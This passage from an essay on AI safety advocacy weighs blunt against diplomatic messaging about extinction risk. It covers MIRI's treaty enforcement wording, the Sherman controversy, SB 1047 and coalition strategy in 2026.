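The career of John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore, shows both the benefit and the risk of provocative statements. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he took up the cause after coming across Yudkowsky's article in Time. The Center for AI Safety later hired him to run its public engagement, but parted ways with him just over two weeks afterward, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down. The Center quickly distanced itself from the remark, but opponents had been calling the Center extremist since 2024.

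Moderates can also hurt radicals. Leahy and Gabe complained that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, had presented scaling policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. That contrast is supposed to help moderates, but it hurt the radicals, because companies racing to build AI could then cite safety researchers who seemed to think a halt was unnecessary.

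### Where they really differ

Soares thinks advocates make too much of whether the risk is 25% or 90%. People with either estimate could tell a politician that the race is reckless and should stop, and he wants them to start there. One commenter with the lower estimate refused, arguing that a campaign to stop AI could make many possible futures much worse. The commenter gave the example of Iranian leftists who were right to say that the Shah's regime was ridiculous and had to end, but got a revolution they had not wanted. Another reader replied that people with this view often end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive, even though they would welcome a well-designed stop. The first commenter admitted to having done this.

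An advocate's estimate of the risk can also change which policy is worth the effort. Suppose that a mild law has a 50% chance of passing and would lower the risk by two percentage points, while a worldwide halt has a 2% chance and would remove the risk entirely. The law is worth one point on average. The halt is worth 1.8 points to somebody who puts the risk at 90%, but only half a point to somebody who puts it at 25%. MIRI thinks that nothing short of a halt would prevent the disaster, which makes the mild law worth nothing unless it leads to a stronger one. But MIRI doesn't want its case to depend on near-certainty, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), its paper, also considers how governments should respond if the chance of extinction is "only" 10%.

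They also disagree about how much time is left. Ngo expected more people to become worried as AI improved, so he thought advocates should avoid alienating future allies. That makes sense if advocates have years to wait. MIRI wrote that the clock was ticking, which is a reason to speak now. But a short deadline also makes MIRI's strategy riskier, because an organisation that loses its invitations may not have time to win them back.

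Soares and a friend who had helped to write SB 1047 disagreed about whether milder language offers any protection. Soares had advised the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the veto, his friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed if the drafters had watered it down a little more. Soares concluded that the message had not got through, since politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance were talking about AI rules as if AI were an ordinary young industry. He conceded that the evidence fitted both views. He also recalled thinking that a more explicit bill would be less likely to pass but would improve the debate, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. He and his friend may therefore have wanted different things from the bill.

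*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* accepts that hostile people will try to turn AI safety into a partisan issue whatever advocates do, but concludes that advocates should at least avoid needlessly giving them material to use. A later reviewer of Ngo's essay was more pessimistic, and thought that under America's electoral system AI safety would polarise voters as soon as it became prominent, however carefully advocates behaved. The attacks on METR in 2026 fit that view, but they might have been less effective without the alarming quotations.

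Soares's evidence that people are ready for blunt talk comes from gathering endorsements for his book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it publicly. This suggests that officials will listen to a blunt argument but still consider it risky to repeat.

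Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the real worry, not being rude, and he accepts that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash. An advocate can politely tell a senator that AI will probably kill everyone. Changing the tone without changing the content is often easy. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* criticises a tweet in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, that AI company leaders would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Yudkowsky could have said that a company with superintelligence would no longer need the government. Proposals for airstrikes are harder to soften because the policy itself shocks people.

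### The same clause in two wordings

MIRI has written about enforcement in both styles. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country outside the agreement. The draft treaty that MIRI published two years later is more diplomatic. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty's first article requires members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on non-members, but doesn't oblige them to enforce it themselves. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also refers to "Protective Actions" and includes a dispute-resolution process to minimize unnecessary actions.

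Suppose a country outside the treaty builds a large computing cluster and refuses for months to shut it down, and the treaty's members then destroy it with a missile. Either wording could describe what the members did.

From the blunt version, that country would have known what to expect, and voters in the member states would have known what they were supporting. Yudkowsky gives similar reasons for it. He wanted people to understand that the treaty would be enforced, and he expected that if he left enforcement out, critics would say he hadn't thought about it. He also cites a view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic warnings as conciliatory. But his sentence, in an article that Time gave him one day to write, leaves out the months of talks and doesn't say who would decide that they had failed.

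A government could sign the diplomatic version more easily, and would keep the option of a milder response, such as sanctions. But a reader can't tell from the phrase "reasonable measures" whether it includes a missile strike. A parliament might approve the wording with only sanctions in mind, and a country tempted to build a cluster might gamble that nobody would attack. An opponent who then pointed out that the phrase could cover bombing would seem to be exposing a secret.

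An advocate could also write something like "Members will first seek inspections and impose sanctions. If these fail, they may destroy the cluster with conventional weapons." This is as honest as Yudkowsky's sentence, and it rules out both private violence and a nuclear first strike. Opponents could still quote only the second sentence. The new wording also would not satisfy the critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, who understood that states would do the bombing and thought the policy was a mistake.

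### What changed in 2026

In 2024 MIRI said it was not investing in protests, although some of its staff attended them. In February 2026 Soares and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and in March Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco. Speaking at a protest was a real change, but Transformer overstates things a little when it calls all this a hard turn towards the public, since MIRI was already planning a popular book in 2024.

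After the firebombing of Altman's home, PauseAI condemned the attack and Yudkowsky defended his 2023 wording. Transformer instead argued that the movement had warned the public before building a coalition broad enough to turn people's fear into political action. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First wants to start with jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, and Sherman calls such subjects "side roads" to the main one. Leicht worries that a coalition like that would stop raising extinction. Soares had already called it a grave mistake to talk about dangers more palatable than the one that motivates you.

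Alfour now puts more weight on ignorance than on dishonesty. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) says that most ordinary people and policymakers have never heard of the extinction risk, and that policy groups worry too much about respectability and the Overton window.

Amodei's change is the most striking. In 2023 Leahy and Gabe complained that he had called a moratorium the most extreme version of an extreme position. In September 2026 he wrote that companies must slow down. If he privately believed this all along, their accusation of dishonesty would apply to him, but he may have changed his mind as the models improved.

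In 2023, Leahy and Gabe imagined that safety staff at the laboratories, and then their leaders, would say publicly that progress should stop. Employees partly did so in their letter of July 2026, which asked for the means to slow down. But the signers' comments fit Ngo's explanation better. He had predicted that people would join the cause as AI became more capable, and most of the comments were about how fast the models were improving, while none were about the duty to be candid.
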